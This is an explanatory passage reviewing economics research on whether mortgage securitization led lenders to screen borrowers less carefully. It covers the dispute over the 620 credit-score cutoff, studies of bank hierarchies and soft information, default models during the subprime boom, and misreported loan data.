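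The similar interest rates are puzzling, because lenders who knew they were taking more risk above 620 should have charged for it. Keys and colleagues suggested that quicker sales may have made up for the extra defaults, but they had no direct evidence. Using other data, Bubb and Kaufman found that interest rates were about 0.06 percentage points higher above the cutoff. They also found jumps at 620 in several other terms, including the size of the loan relative to the house's value and to the borrower's income. If these jumps are real, the borrowers on the two sides were less alike than Keys and colleagues believed.

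### Loans with full paperwork

If lenders were checking soft information less carefully, this should have mattered less for borrowers who documented their income and assets. Full-documentation loans had their own cutoff at 600, the lowest score that Fair Isaac, which created the FICO score, and the credit bureaus considered acceptable. The number of these loans also roughly doubled at the cutoff, but Keys and colleagues found no significant jump in defaults. They concluded that securitization did harm only where soft information was important.

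The effect was probably smaller for borrowers with full documentation, but the study did not show that it was absent. Across all years, the default rate on full-documentation loans jumped by 1.0 percentage point at 600, about half the 1.9-point jump for low-documentation loans at 620, though the two results come from different cutoffs and from borrowers with different credit histories. Running the same test at every other score suggested that a jump as large as the one at 600 would occur by chance about one time in four, so the study could not distinguish it from zero. Estimates that controlled for loan terms put it close to zero or slightly below.

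### The laws in Georgia and New Jersey

Lenders might have chosen 620 for reasons unrelated to securitization. Keys and colleagues tried to rule this out by studying two state laws against predatory lending. Georgia's took effect in October 2002. It allowed unlimited punitive damages against lenders that broke its rules, and the liability passed to whoever later owned the loan. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools with Georgia loans, and the state relaxed the law within months. New Jersey's law was in force in its strict form from December 2003 to May 2004.

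If lenders used 620 only because loans above it were easier to sell, the jumps should have faded while the laws made selling difficult. The jump in the number of low-documentation loans did fall, from about 212 to 11, which Keys and colleagues reported as a drop of around 95 percent. But low-documentation lending fell at all scores, from an average of 150 loans per score to 16. The jump therefore shrank from about 1.4 times the average to about two-thirds of it, so the cutoff was weaker but still there.

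Oddly, loans above 620 defaulted less than loans below it while the laws were in force, and at about the same rate before and after. Keys and colleagues emphasized that defaults above 620 rose relative to those below once the laws were relaxed, as they had predicted. Bubb and Kaufman pointed out that the theory predicts a jump in defaults at 620 in normal times and none under the laws. In these two states, there was no jump in normal times and a drop under the laws.

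Bubb and Kaufman also doubted that the laws affected only sales, since both were meant to prevent bad loans. Georgia's law banned certain expensive loans unless the borrower received counselling and the lender reasonably believed that the borrower could pay. Such rules would probably have more effect above 620, where there were more risky loans to prevent. Bubb and Kaufman then compared the two states with their neighbours and found no sign that the laws reduced the share of loans sold. Lenders in Georgia sold 98.5 percent of loans while the law was in force and 96.3 percent in the six months before and after.

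But their figures include ordinary mortgages, most of which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac would have bought anyway. A sharp fall in the share of subprime loans sold might therefore hardly change the total. Keys and colleagues couldn't measure the subprime share either, because their main database contained only loans that had been sold. So the evidence from the laws doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

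### Where the cutoff came from

Bubb and Kaufman thought that Keys and colleagues had misread the original guidance. In a 1995 letter to lenders, Freddie Mac sorted borrowers into three groups by credit score. Borrowers above 660 needed only a basic review. For borrowers between 620 and 660, the lender had to go through the whole credit history. For those below 620, it had to make a "particularly detailed review" and should normally take the score as a strong sign that the borrower would not repay. Fannie Mae issued similar instructions in 1997. Neither company refused loans below 620, and Fannie Mae wrote that it had no minimum score. The two companies were therefore telling lenders how carefully to check borrowers, and the lenders' contracts obliged them to comply.

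The rule then spread through software. Most lenders ran applications through a program from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac. If the program approved an application, the lender usually made the loan without looking further. If it referred the application, an underwriter might ask for more documents or interview the applicant. The programs had an extra rule for scores below 620, so an underwriter was more likely to review an applicant with a score of 619 than one with 620. Lenders also used these programs for loans they kept or sold to private investors.

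A lender that keeps every loan could have a good reason for such a rule. Suppose that a close check costs 4 on a loan of 100, that it catches half of the borrowers who would default, and that a default loses everything. The check is worth making only if at least 8 percent of applicants with a given score would default. Just below the score at which 8 percent would default, the lender checks 100 applicants and turns away 4 of the 8 bad ones. It makes 96 loans, and about 4.2 percent of them default. Just above that score, the lender skips the check and makes all 100 loans, and almost 8 percent of them default. Both the number of loans and the default rate jump at the cutoff, although the lender has sold none of the loans. This is a simplified version of Bubb and Kaufman's model, in which the jumps occur because a lender has to make a check in full or not at all.

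Keys and colleagues knew about the Freddie Mac letter. They took it as the source of the private investors' habit and assumed that it did not directly change what lenders did. Bubb and Kaufman found this implausible, since Freddie Mac had addressed the letter to the lenders.

### Did loans above 620 have a better chance of being sold?

Comparing loans on either side of 620 isolates the effect of securitization on defaults only if two conditions hold. Being above 620 must change the chance that the lender sells the loan (the first stage), and it must affect defaults only by changing that chance (the exclusion restriction). In the scholarship example, the first stage fails if the state also pays students who score 79. The exclusion restriction fails if a score of 80 also gets a student into a better college, because then nobody can tell whether the money or the college made the difference.

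Keys and colleagues showed that the number of securitized loans doubled at 620. That is not enough for a first stage. Suppose 1,000 people apply at each score. At 619 the lender approves 100 and sells 90 of the loans, and at 620 it approves 200 and sells 180. The number of securitized loans doubles, but the lender keeps one loan in ten in both cases, so it has the same reason to check applicants. Keys and colleagues measured the chance that a potential borrower would end up with a securitized loan, which goes up if lenders sell a larger share of their loans or if they make more of them.

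Bubb and Kaufman used data from the companies that collect mortgage payments, which covered loans that lenders kept as well as loans they sold. They separated conforming loans, which were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, from jumbo loans, which were too large. The table shows their estimates at 620. A loan counts as a default if it fell at least 61 days behind within 36 months, or within 18 months if it was made in 2008 or 2009.

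| Loans | Increase in number of loans | Default rate just below 620 | Jump in default rate | Share sold just below 620 | Jump in share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 2003–2007 | 36% | 23.2% | 3.3 points | 93.5% | −0.6 points |
| Jumbo, 2003–2007 | 84% | 31.2% | 3.4 points | 80.7% | 2.0 points |
| Low-documentation, 2003–2007 | 54% | 22.4% | 7.9 points | 91.7% | −0.9 points |
| Full-documentation, 2003–2007 | 34% | 25.2% | 0.9 points | 93.4% | −0.4 points |
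| All loans, January 2008 to June 2009 | 45% | 13.4% | 0.7 points | 97.4% | 0.2 points |

In every row, lenders made many more loans at 620 and the loans were worse, but the share sold barely changed. For most of the 2003 to 2007 groups, that share fell slightly, which should have made lenders a little more careful.

They also applied the method of Keys and colleagues to just the loans that lenders had kept. There were about 41 percent more of these loans just above 620 than just below it, and their default rate was 6.5 percentage points higher. By the same reasoning, this would mean that keeping loans makes lenders careless. A simpler explanation is that lenders approved more people above 620, so there were more loans of every kind.

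The 2008 and 2009 figures test the exclusion restriction. Private securitization of subprime loans had almost ended by then, with about $2 billion of new subprime bonds in 2008 and $0.9 billion in 2009. But the jump in lending at 620 continued, and it was largest in 2009 and 2010, so lenders must by then have had some reason for the cutoff other than private investors' preferences. However, Fannie Mae introduced minimum scores, with exceptions, in 2008, so lenders may have had reasons to avoid low scores that they didn't have during the boom. The older guidance doesn't fully explain the jump either, because the jump was only about 6 percent in the late 1990s, when that guidance was already in force. The gradual spread of the software may account for the later growth, but Bubb and Kaufman did not measure this.

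Even if loans above 620 had been easier to sell, careless screening might not have caused the extra defaults. Easier sales would let lenders offer more credit at that score, and the additional borrowers would be riskier on average, even if lenders checked each one as carefully as before. Bubb and Kaufman raise this as a separate objection, because the design cannot distinguish lenders checking less from lenders deliberately accepting more risk.

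### Choosing only low-documentation loans

Bubb and Kaufman also objected to selecting loans by whether the lender asked for proof of income, because asking for it is itself a way of checking a borrower. Suppose a risky applicant finds it hard to prove his income. If his score is 625, he can get a loan without proof, and he becomes a low-documentation borrower. If his score is 615, the lender insists on proof, and he either provides it or gets no loan. The low-documentation group therefore gains risky borrowers at 620, and its default rate would jump there even if lenders had relaxed only the demand for proof.

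Bubb and Kaufman (2011), in a companion paper, *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules*, found that 22 percent of low-documentation loans just below 620 defaulted, compared with 25 percent of full-documentation loans. Just above 620, 30 percent of low-documentation loans defaulted, compared with 26 percent of full-documentation loans. The share of loans with low documentation also jumped at 620.

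The selection can't account for the whole jump in defaults, since defaults also rose by 3.3 points for conforming loans of every kind. But it makes the size of the low-documentation jump unreliable. It also weakens the claim that only low-documentation loans got worse, because some of the difference between the two groups comes from borrowers moving between them.

### One mortgage market or two

Keys and colleagues replied in an unpublished paper in 2010, and then published a shorter version. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, Keys, Seru and Vig (2012) argued that lenders made loans for two separate markets, one selling to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and the other to private investors. In their view, only the private investors used 620 when deciding what to buy, and only for low-documentation loans, so combining the two markets, as Bubb and Kaufman had, would hide the change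 at 620. They also argued that securitization affected lenders through both the share of loans sold and the time it took to sell them.

Bubb and Kaufman quote estimates from the unpublished reply. Among low-documentation loans outside the agency market, the share sold rose by 5.4 percentage points at 620, from about 72 to 77 percent, and the default rate rose by 7.1 points, from about 35 to 42 percent. If those estimates are right, the share of loans sold does jump at the cutoff in this part of the market, so the first stage exists there.

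But the effect looks too large for its supposed cause. If defaults rose in proportion to the chance of a sale, a lender certain to sell its loans would have a default rate about 131 percentage points higher than one certain to keep them, which is impossible. A small change in the chance of a sale could have a large effect if it pushed lenders past the point where checking is no longer profitable, as in the simple yes-or-no model. But many lenders would have had to be near that point at the same score. The reply also gave figures for a single lender, whose share of loans sold rose by only 1.7 points while its default rate rose by 10. Bubb and Kaufman thought it more likely that lenders had changed how they checked at 620, and that this had changed how easily the loans sold.

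Time to sale could still matter, because a lender bears the loss if a loan goes bad before a buyer takes it. Keys and colleagues first estimated that low-documentation private loans just above 620 sold 1.9 months sooner than those just below, then corrected the figure to 1.1 months after Bubb and Kaufman asked about it. Bubb and Kaufman found a gap of 0.6 months in a similar sample and almost none for conforming loans overall. The largest gap they found was 0.7 months, for jumbo loans. Only 0.63 percent of those loans defaulted during the extra time, while 31.2 percent defaulted in total. They also found no sign that buyers had returned more of the loans below 620 to their lenders.

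They answered the two-market argument by noting that 18 percent of conforming loans had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private securitizers at another. Countrywide's 2005 annual report describes selling nonprime loans to both. Among conforming loans with scores from 600 to 619, Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and their government counterpart Ginnie Mae owned 56 percent six months after the loan was made, private securitizers owned 35 percent and lenders had kept 9 percent. So a lender making a loan at 619 could not have been sure who would buy it.

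This shows that the markets overlapped, but not that they were one market. Even if the true overlap was well above 18 percent, many lenders may have known from the start which buyer they were lending for. About 68 percent of conforming loans had gone to the agencies, so a change of five percentage points among some of the private loans could easily go unnoticed in the total. Jumbo loans provide a better test, because almost all the buyers were private. The share of jumbo loans sold rose by only 2 percentage points at 620, while the number of loans rose by 84 percent.

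The two sides also disagree about whether defaults jump at 620 among loans that the agencies bought. Keys and colleagues found no jump. Bubb and Kaufman, using the same database, found a jump of 3.2 percentage points, from 16.8 percent, and still found it when they tried to replicate the other team's sample. They asked for the code behind the other team's result and report that they did not receive it. Their finding would mean that lenders applied the cutoff in both markets.

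Both teams agree that lenders made more loans just above 620 and that many of those loans were worse. There is good evidence that lenders relaxed their checks at that score. But Keys and colleagues have not shown that lenders did so because those loans were easier to sell, since the guidance and the software gave lenders a separate reason to check less closely above 620. Finding a jump in securitization at 620 in one part of the market doesn't solve that problem, because the separate reason still violates the exclusion restriction, which requires the cutoff to affect checks only through securitization.

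Bubb and Kaufman wrote that their evidence leaves open whether securitization did harm. Their argument is about what a cutoff can reveal. A lender might have checked everyone less carefully because it planned to sell every loan, and comparing loans at 619 and 620 would miss this. Lenders had also adopted the agencies' rule partly because they wanted to sell to the agencies, so in this case selling loans came with a rule about how to check them.

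### How long lenders took over each application

*Screen More, Sell Later* (Adelino, Wei and Zhao, 2025) measures screening more directly, by counting the days between a loan's application and its closing, when lenders order appraisals, collect documents and make other inquiries. For loans from 2002 to 2007 that ended up in private securitizations, lenders took significantly longer to close when the borrower's score was just below 620 than when it was just above. The difference was larger for low-documentation loans than for loans with full documentation.

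The difference in closing times confirms that lenders treated the two groups differently, which defaults alone could only suggest. Closing time is an imperfect measure of effort, since a loan may also close late because the borrower is selling another house, but borrowers' own delays shouldn't change abruptly at 620. The result does not settle the older dispute, because lenders could have spent more time on applications below 620 either because the guidance told them to or because loans above 620 were easier to sell.

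Away from the cutoff, Adelino and colleagues found that lenders took longer to process loans that looked riskier on paper. Among loans that looked equally risky, the ones that took longer defaulted less, and lenders waited longer to sell them. Adelino and colleagues explain this with a model in which a lender that has checked a loan carefully delays the sale to signal that the loan is good, much as it could by keeping a share. In the model, being able to send this signal also gives the lender more reason to check. The delay in selling loans below 620, which Keys and colleagues treated as a cause of more careful checking, could therefore be partly a result of it.

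## What was lost when distant investors relied on recorded facts

If lenders learned less about borrowers at every credit score as they sold more of their loans, comparing borrowers who scored 619 with those who scored 620 would not show it. Investors would have missed it too, because they estimated future defaults from credit scores, loan-to-value ratios and interest rates. Their estimates were far too low for loans made in 2005 and 2006. Economists had already studied a smaller version of the problem inside banks, where one person meets the borrower and another decides on the loan.

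### Why a loan officer stops asking

When a large bank takes over a small one, the merged bank usually lends less to small businesses, even though the loans it gives up seem to have been profitable on average. *Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein 2000, journal version 2002) explains this with the example of a loan officer in Little Rock. He gets to know the president of a small company and decides that she is honest and careful, but he can't prove it in a report. He could lend to her anyway if he ran his own bank, but at a large bank someone above him may decide that prospects are better in Tulsa and cut the money for Little Rock. Because he expects that he may not be able to use what he learns, he finds out less in the first place.

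In the model, a manager has two units of money and two projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. Suppose a good project returns 10 with one unit and 16 with two, and a bad one returns 2 with one unit. A manager who can't tell them apart puts one unit into each. Half of the time, one project is good and the other bad, and a manager who knows which is which puts both units into the good one and gets 16 instead of 12. Knowing is therefore worth 2 on average. Now suppose headquarters takes his money away a quarter of the time and doubles it another quarter. With no money he has nothing to decide, and with four units he fills both projects, since each can take only two. Knowing then helps him half as often and is worth 1. If the effort of finding out is equivalent to losing 1.5, he makes it at his own bank but not at the large one.

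The result reverses if the manager can prove what he finds. A convincing report wins his office more money, so a large bank may give him more reason to investigate than a small one would. Stein thought managers would then write too many reports, working hard to produce evidence for their superiors and neglecting whatever they couldn't document.

### A loan officer's opinion on its way up the bank

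Liberti and Mian (2008), in *Estimating the Effect of Hierarchies on Information Use*, tested whether opinions lose influence with distance, using the files on all 424 corporate clients of a multinational bank in Argentina in 1998. For each client, a loan officer copied figures such as profit and debt from the audited accounts, visited the firm, and scored it from 1 to 7 on matters such as the quality of its management. Loan officers approved about 27 percent of the loans themselves, and the rest went to one of four higher levels for a decision.

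If the person approving a loan trusts the loan officer's opinion, a firm the officer scores higher should get more credit than one with the same accounts and a lower score. Liberti and Mian found that the officer's score was much less strongly linked to the amount of credit when someone higher up approved the loan, while the firm's accounts were more strongly linked to it.

The bank's manual fixed each firm's level from facts such as its size, industry and credit history, before the loan officer had gathered his information. This makes it less likely that the bank sent firms to higher levels because their accounts were more informative. Liberti and Mian applied the manual by hand and got the actual level for all 424 firms. The rules had cutoffs, so similar firms could end up at different levels. The result held when Liberti and Mian controlled for all 19 facts the rules used and compared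 only firms handled by the same loan officer.

Loan officers' opinions lost influence suddenly between the second and third approval levels, and only when the approver worked in a different region from the loan officer. Experienced officers' opinions lost less influence, and the most subjective scores lost the most. Approvers apparently needed some contact with a loan officer to know what the officer's scores meant.

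This may have happened because approvers discounted good opinions or because loan officers took less care over scores that someone else would use. Liberti and Mian did not try to determine which, but they cite a 2004 study by Liberti that found loan officers with more formal authority put more effort into gathering soft information. The clients were large firms with an average credit line of $16.6 million, and the data exclude rejected applicants, so the results may not apply directly to home loans.

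Distance also has advantages when a bank can't trust its own staff. In *How organizational hierarchy affects information production*, Skrastins and Vig (2019) studied a reorganization of about 2,000 bank branches in India. Branches that became more hierarchical rejected more borrowers, wrote more standardized contracts and had worse loans. But hierarchical branches did better where corruption was common, because hierarchy made it harder for staff to use lending for their own gain.

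### Two borrowers with the same score

An approver in another region could have phoned the loan officer, but a bond investor had only the recorded facts. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, modelled how this affects lending. In their model, a lender sees hard information for free and can pay for soft information, but investors see only the hard information and the loan's interest rate.

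Suppose 100 applicants have the same middling credit score and each asks for a loan of 100. Thirty are safe, with a 1 percent chance of default, 60 are ordinary, with a 5 percent chance, and 10 are bad, with a 20 percent chance. The lender recovers nothing from a loan that defaults. Safe applicants can borrow elsewhere, so they will pay at most 8 percent interest. Ordinary applicants will pay up to 12 percent, and bad ones will accept any rate. The lender can learn each applicant's type at a cost of 1 per applicant.

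| | Loans made | Interest rate | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender pays for soft information | 90 | 8% for the safe, 12% for the ordinary | 3.7% |
| Lender uses the score alone | 70 | 12% for everyone | 7.1% |

A lender that keeps its loans buys the information, because it expects to earn 5.9 per applicant with it, before its cost, and 2.8 without it. Suppose instead that the lender sells all its loans. If investors believed that it had turned away the bad applicants, they would pay 106.4 for each 12 percent loan. The lender could then lend to the bad applicants too and make 6.4 on each. Investors know this, so they pay 104, the average value of a mixed pool, and the lender has no reason to pay for the information. The default rate among people with this score nearly doubles, although nothing on record about them has changed. Safe applicants also lose out, because the lender no longer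 offers them an 8 percent rate.

The example also shows why interest rates would become a poorer guide to default. When the lender knows its borrowers, the rate reflects some of what it knows, so the 8 percent loans default 1 percent of the time and the 12 percent loans 5 percent of the time. When the lender stops asking, everyone with this score pays the same rate. The journal version, by Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), reports that rates did become a worse predictor of default as securitization increased. This version puts more weight on how lenders chose loans. A lender that is paid for what it reports will want loans that look good on the reported variables, even if unreported information suggests the borrower is a poor risk.

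### Applying an old model to new loans

Rajan and colleagues tested this on securitized subprime loans for home purchases made from 1997 to 2006. Over those years the average credit score in the sample rose from 611 to 636, so by that measure borrowers were getting safer. But the average loan also rose from 80.5 to 87 percent of the value of the house. Stein had used mortgages as an example of loans that suit a distant lender, because tax returns show the borrower's income. In this sample, the share of low-documentation loans, which came without proof of income, rose from 25 to 44 percent.

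Interest rates came to depend much more on the recorded facts. The credit score and the loan-to-value ratio together explained 3 percent of the variation in rates in 1997, 14 percent in 2000, 32 percent in 2003 and 50 percent in 2006. In 1997, a borrower who took a loan for 90 percent of the house's value paid a rate about 0.3 percentage points higher than one with the same score who borrowed 80 percent. By 2006 the difference was about 1.15 points. Defaults became harder to predict, though they should have become easier if lenders had simply learned to trust scores as subprime borrowers built up longer records.

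Rates for people with the same score also moved closer together. For scores from 500 to 599, the standard deviation of rates (a measure of how widely they vary) averaged 2.2 percentage points and shrank by about 0.15 a year. For higher scores it shrank by about 0.05 a year. This roughly fits the theory, because soft information should matter most for people with poor credit records. But the spread shrank more than four times as fast for scores in the 730s as for those in the 630s, which the theory doesn't explain.

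In their main test, Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to 267,511 loans from 1997 to 2000, when lenders sold about 35 percent of subprime loans on average. The model estimated the chance of default within two years from the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and level of documentation. They then applied it, unchanged, to loans from 2001 to 2006, when lenders sold about 70 percent. The predicted rate in the table is the actual default rate minus their average prediction error.

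| Year of loan | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 12.0% | 16.0% | 4.0 |
| 2002 | 9.4% | 14.1% | 4.7 |
| 2003 | 6.9% | 11.9% | 5.0 |
| 2004 | 6.1% | 13.9% | 7.8 |
| 2005 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 14.7 |
| 2006 | 7.7% | 33.2% | 25.5 |

The predicted default rate halved between 2001 and 2004, when credit scores were rising. Market interest rates were also falling, which may have skewed the predictions because the model treated a low interest rate as a sign of a safe borrower. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduces that problem, and cut the error to 8.3 points for 2005 and 15.1 for 2006.

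House prices explain much of the rest. Rajan and colleagues added the actual change in each state's house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known. The error fell to 4.9 points for 2005 and 6.1 for 2006. For loans made by 2004, adding house prices made little difference, because prices were still rising when those borrowers defaulted.

So about 6 of the 33 percentage points of defaults on 2006 loans remain unexplained after allowing for the recorded facts, earlier experience and house prices. That is a better estimate of the effect of lost information than 25.5. It may still be too small, because a model refitted on loans from 2001 onwards already accounts for some of the decline in screening, or too large, because it includes the effect of anything else that got worse in those years and isn't in the model.

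### Which borrowers the model misjudged

The errors were largest where soft information should have been most useful. Among 2006 loans, the original model's error was about 7.8 points larger for a borrower whose credit score was 70 points lower, and about 1.9 points larger for a loan whose loan-to-value ratio was 10 points higher.

Documentation mattered too. Separate models for low-documentation and full-documentation loans, refitted every year, had almost the same average error for loans made in 2001 and 2002. For 2006 loans, the error was 20.1 points with low documentation and 9.8 with full documentation. Local house prices probably don't explain the gap, because the two kinds of loan were concentrated in mostly the same places and the gap remained when Rajan and colleagues took house prices into account. Still, 9.8 points is a large error, so full documentation did not make the old model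 reliable.

As a check, they repeated the test using only the early years, when the share of loans sold was low. A model fitted to low-documentation loans from 1997 and 1998 underpredicted the 1999 default rate of 11 percent by 0.9 percentage points. A model that also included 1999 loans missed the 2000 rate of 11.9 percent by 1.0 percentage point. Neither error was distinguishable from zero.

However, every loan in the database had been sold, including those from 1997. The theory predicts better screening of the early loans only if lenders were unsure at the time whether they would sell them. Rajan and colleagues assume they were unsure, because investors often picked loans at random from a batch and left the rest with the lender. They also had no figures for how much each lender sold. Their evidence is a market-wide trend over ten years, and other things besides securitization changed in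 that time.

They did test two other explanations. The first, similar to an objection Bubb and Kaufman had raised, is that selling loans made funding cheaper, so lenders deliberately accepted riskier borrowers. Lenders who knew that some borrowers were riskier would have charged them more, which would have widened the range of interest rates at each credit score, but the range narrowed. The second is that borrowers learned to inflate their credit scores before applying. An inflated score should fall soon after the loan is made. In another dataset, such falls were more common among borrowers with high scores, whereas the default model's errors were largest for those with low scores.

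The economist Robert Lucas had warned in 1976 that a relationship measured under one set of incentives may not hold under another. In *Subprime mortgage crisis*, a University of Michigan press release about the study, Rajan said that the same hard information "can mean something very different" once lenders sell their loans. Adding older data could therefore make a model worse, because it would mix loans made under different incentives.

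The rating agencies don't seem to have allowed for the extra defaults. If they had, they would have required a thicker layer of lower-rated bonds beneath the AAA ones in the pools where the model was most wrong. Among pools made up of at least 30 percent low-documentation loans, Rajan and colleagues found hardly any relationship between the size of the model's errors and the thickness of that layer. In November 2007, Standard & Poor's raised the defaults its own model predicted for no-documentation loans by about 60 percent.

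### Three ways to lose the same fact

The lender might never phone the employer of the applicant whose overtime will end by Christmas. It might phone, learn that the overtime is ending and make the loan anyway, because the investors' records have no field for that information. Or it might adjust the recorded figures, for example by entering the overtime as regular pay. In all three cases, the investor ends up with a loan that is riskier than it looks, and a default model fitted to older loans would underestimate the risk.

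A fuller file would have helped only in the second case, where the lender had already phoned the employer and investors could have paid it to pass on what it learned. A lender that hadn't phoned had nothing to pass on, and one that was adjusting the figures could have adjusted the extra ones too.

The evidence that lenders never collected the information is indirect. It includes Liberti's finding about authority and effort, and Adelino and colleagues' finding that loans just above 620 closed faster. The narrowing of interest rates fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because a lender could know about the overtime and still charge the standard rate.

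The files from Argentina are the best evidence that information can be collected and then lose its influence. The bank recorded the loan officers' scores and passed them up to distant approvers, who gave them less weight. The Rajan study could not show that subprime lenders also knew more than they reported, because it had no data on the loans they kept to compare with those they sold.

Under the third possibility, that figures were made to fit, some figures were true but had become less informative because lenders chose loans based on them. The rise in average scores while defaults were also rising could be an example. Other figures were false, and Rajan and colleagues could not separate deliberate false statements from poor checking. They treat failing to notice an inflated appraisal as a loss of soft information, because a careful lender would notice it. But a lender that asked for the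 inflated appraisal would produce the same error in their model. Separating carelessness from deliberate false statements requires checking the loan records against other sources.

### Where recorded facts improved lending

Hard information can sometimes be a good substitute for personal knowledge. Rajan and colleagues describe a 2008 paper by Einav, Jenkins and Levin on information technology in consumer lending, which found that dealerships offering subprime car loans became more profitable when they made better use of hard information. The extra profit came from refusing the riskiest borrowers and offering better terms to the safest, as a good loan officer is supposed to do.

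The early mortgage data also support this, since a model using only recorded facts predicted the default rates on 1999 and 2000 loans to within about one percentage point. Even then, credit scores did not include income or savings, and a 1993 study at Freddie Mac found that they were about 25 percent less able to predict mortgage defaults three to five years after the loan was made.

Refusing risky borrowers could raise a car dealership's profits only if the dealership would otherwise have borne some of the loss on their loans, so it had a reason to care whether its data was right. Subprime investors, by contrast, used similar data to judge loans made by someone else, who had been paid for them.

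## Loan records: sold loans, kept loans and false statements

Rajan and colleagues had data only on loans that lenders had sold, and they treated the recorded facts as accurate. Other economists obtained records of the loans that lenders kept. Some also checked the loan files against credit reports and property records to see whether they were accurate.

### Banks and neighbourhoods

When investors stopped buying private mortgage bonds in the summer of 2007, banks that had been making loans to sell ended up holding many of those loans. *Originate-to-distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis* (Purnanandam, 2011) compared banks that had relied heavily on selling loans with banks that had not. The heavy sellers later wrote off more mortgages and had more borrowers in default. Differences in borrowers' recorded quality, the location of the houses and the banks' cost of capital did not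 explain the gap. Purnanandam concluded that the heavy sellers had not spent resources on screening. The effect was larger at banks with little capital, which fits Holmström and Tirole's argument that a monitor needs its own money at stake.

The freeze made it possible to observe loans that the banks would otherwise have sold within months. The test is weaker if buyers had already turned some of those loans down. Banks that relied on selling loans may also have been less careful for other reasons, such as a push to grow quickly.

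Mian and Sufi (2009) compared American zip codes. From 2002 to 2005, mortgage lending grew much faster in zip codes where many people had poor credit scores in 1996, even though incomes there were growing more slowly than elsewhere and sometimes falling. It was the only period in eighteen years when lending grew fastest where incomes grew slowest. The extra lending closely tracked the growth of subprime securitization, and defaults rose most in the same places in 2007. This is good evidence that investors' money drove the lending, rather than better prospects for borrowers. Like the jump in defaults at 620, it doesn't show whether lenders checked each borrower less or knowingly accepted more risk.

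Adelino, Schoar and Severino (2016) disputed the account using the incomes of individual borrowers. They found that lending had grown along with those incomes, and that middle- and higher-income borrowers made up a growing share of defaults. Mian and Sufi replied that many of the incomes were false, because in zip codes with poor credit scores, the incomes on mortgage applications had risen much faster than the incomes residents reported to the tax authorities. The dispute over who received the loans therefore depended on whether the loan records were accurate.

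### One bank's sold and kept loans

*Securitization and Loan Performance* (Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil, 2014) uses the complete records of one large mortgage bank. The bank made 721,767 loans between January 2004 and February 2008 and sold 89 percent of them. Brokers brought in 90 percent of the loans, and 71 percent had low documentation, compared with about 60 percent and 25 percent nationally. The bank's experience is therefore an exaggerated version of the national one. By January 2009, 28.7 percent of its borrowers were at least 60 days behind on their payments.

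Jiang and colleagues found that the bank made worse loans where it expected to sell them more easily. It was about 2.7 percentage points more likely to sell a loan with a credit score from 620 to 639 than one with a slightly lower score. Of borrowers with a score of 619, 41.2 percent fell behind, compared with 46.8 percent at 620. Adjusting for differences in the loans and borrowers reduced the gap to 4.5 points. The dispute over what else changed at 620 applies here too. The bank was also more likely to sell loans above 660, but most of the jump in delinquency there disappeared after the same adjustment. Jiang and colleagues took this to mean that the bank had neglected soft information at 620, while at 660 it had openly offered riskier kinds of loan.

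The loans it actually sold, however, did better than the ones it kept.

| Source of the loan and paperwork | Sold loans that fell behind | Kept loans that fell behind |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own staff, full documentation | 13.7% | 10.2% |
| Bank's own staff, low documentation | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Broker, full documentation | 23.2% | 27.2% |
| Broker, low documentation | 31.7% | 39.0% |
| All loans | 28.2% | 32.9% |

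The kept loans did better than the sold ones only in the group where the bank had dealt with the borrower directly and had full paperwork. These were the loans on which the bank was most likely to know something that buyers didn't. But when Jiang and colleagues compared loans with similar recorded characteristics, the kept loans looked slightly worse even in this group.

The two results are compatible. Suppose 20 of every 100 loans go bad when a lender plans to keep them, and 30 go bad when it plans to sell them and so checks less. Consider 100 loans made to be sold. Two months later, buyers refuse five because the borrowers have already stopped paying, and leave another five at random. The lender keeps those ten, of which about six go bad. The buyers get the other 90, of which about 24 go bad, or 26 percent. The sold loans go bad less often than the kept ones, but more often than the 20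 percent that careful checking would have produced.

Jiang and colleagues found that something similar had happened at the bank. Private investors took about two months on average, and sometimes four, to complete a purchase. They usually examined a random 5 to 10 percent of the loans, and some also asked to see the worst loans in the pool. Some contracts let them return loans that went bad soon after the sale. Once the researchers accounted for borrowers who had fallen behind within six months, the difference between sold and kept loans vanished for loans made by the bank's own staff and shrank by more than half for brokered loans.

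Investors also used news about local house prices. If prices in an area had fallen by 10 percent in the six months after the bank made a loan, the bank was about five percentage points less likely to sell it. When Jiang and colleagues accounted for house prices, no difference remained between sold and kept loans in any of the four groups. The closing of the market in 2007 can't be the whole explanation, because brokered loans made before June of that year showed the same pattern.

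So the bank's carelessness hurt the bank as well, but most of the loss went to investors, who ended up with about seven of every eight delinquent loans because the bank sold so much. Jiang and colleagues had no data on sale prices, so investors may have been choosing cheaper loans as well as better ones. Bank officials told them that the bank had not cut prices aggressively to sell more.

Their result may not hold for other lenders. They cite a 2009 study by Elul, which found that securitized mortgages performed worse, and work by Benmelech, Dlugosz and Ivashina, which found no difference among corporate loans. A lender that sells within days gives buyers little time to learn anything new, and a lender that chooses which loans to sell can keep the good ones. The difference in performance between sold and kept loans therefore depends on who chose the loans and what they knew, as well as on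 how carefully the lender made them.

### Checking the files against other records

None of these comparisons would reveal a false entry in a loan file. Suppose a borrower buys a house for $200,000 with a first mortgage of $160,000 and a second loan for the remaining $40,000. If the file leaves out the second loan, investors think the borrower put in $40,000 of his own money. If the house's price then falls by 10 percent, they think he still has $20,000 to lose by walking away, when he actually owes $20,000 more than the house is worth.

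Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) looked for such cases by comparing what investors were told about loans in private mortgage pools with credit bureau records on the borrowers from the same time. In 7 to 14 percent of loans, depending on the measure, investors received false information about the borrower's stake in the house. These loans defaulted about 70 percent more often than similar loans with accurate information. An earlier draft also counted borrowers who said they would live in the house but had their main home elsewhere. People are more likely to stop paying for a house they don't live in. In that draft, about one loan in ten had at least one of the two kinds of false statement.

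Some of these cases could be mistakes in matching the two sets of records. But random mistakes would flag good and bad loans alike, so they would not produce a group that defaulted so much more often. The authors seem right to treat most of the mismatches as real.

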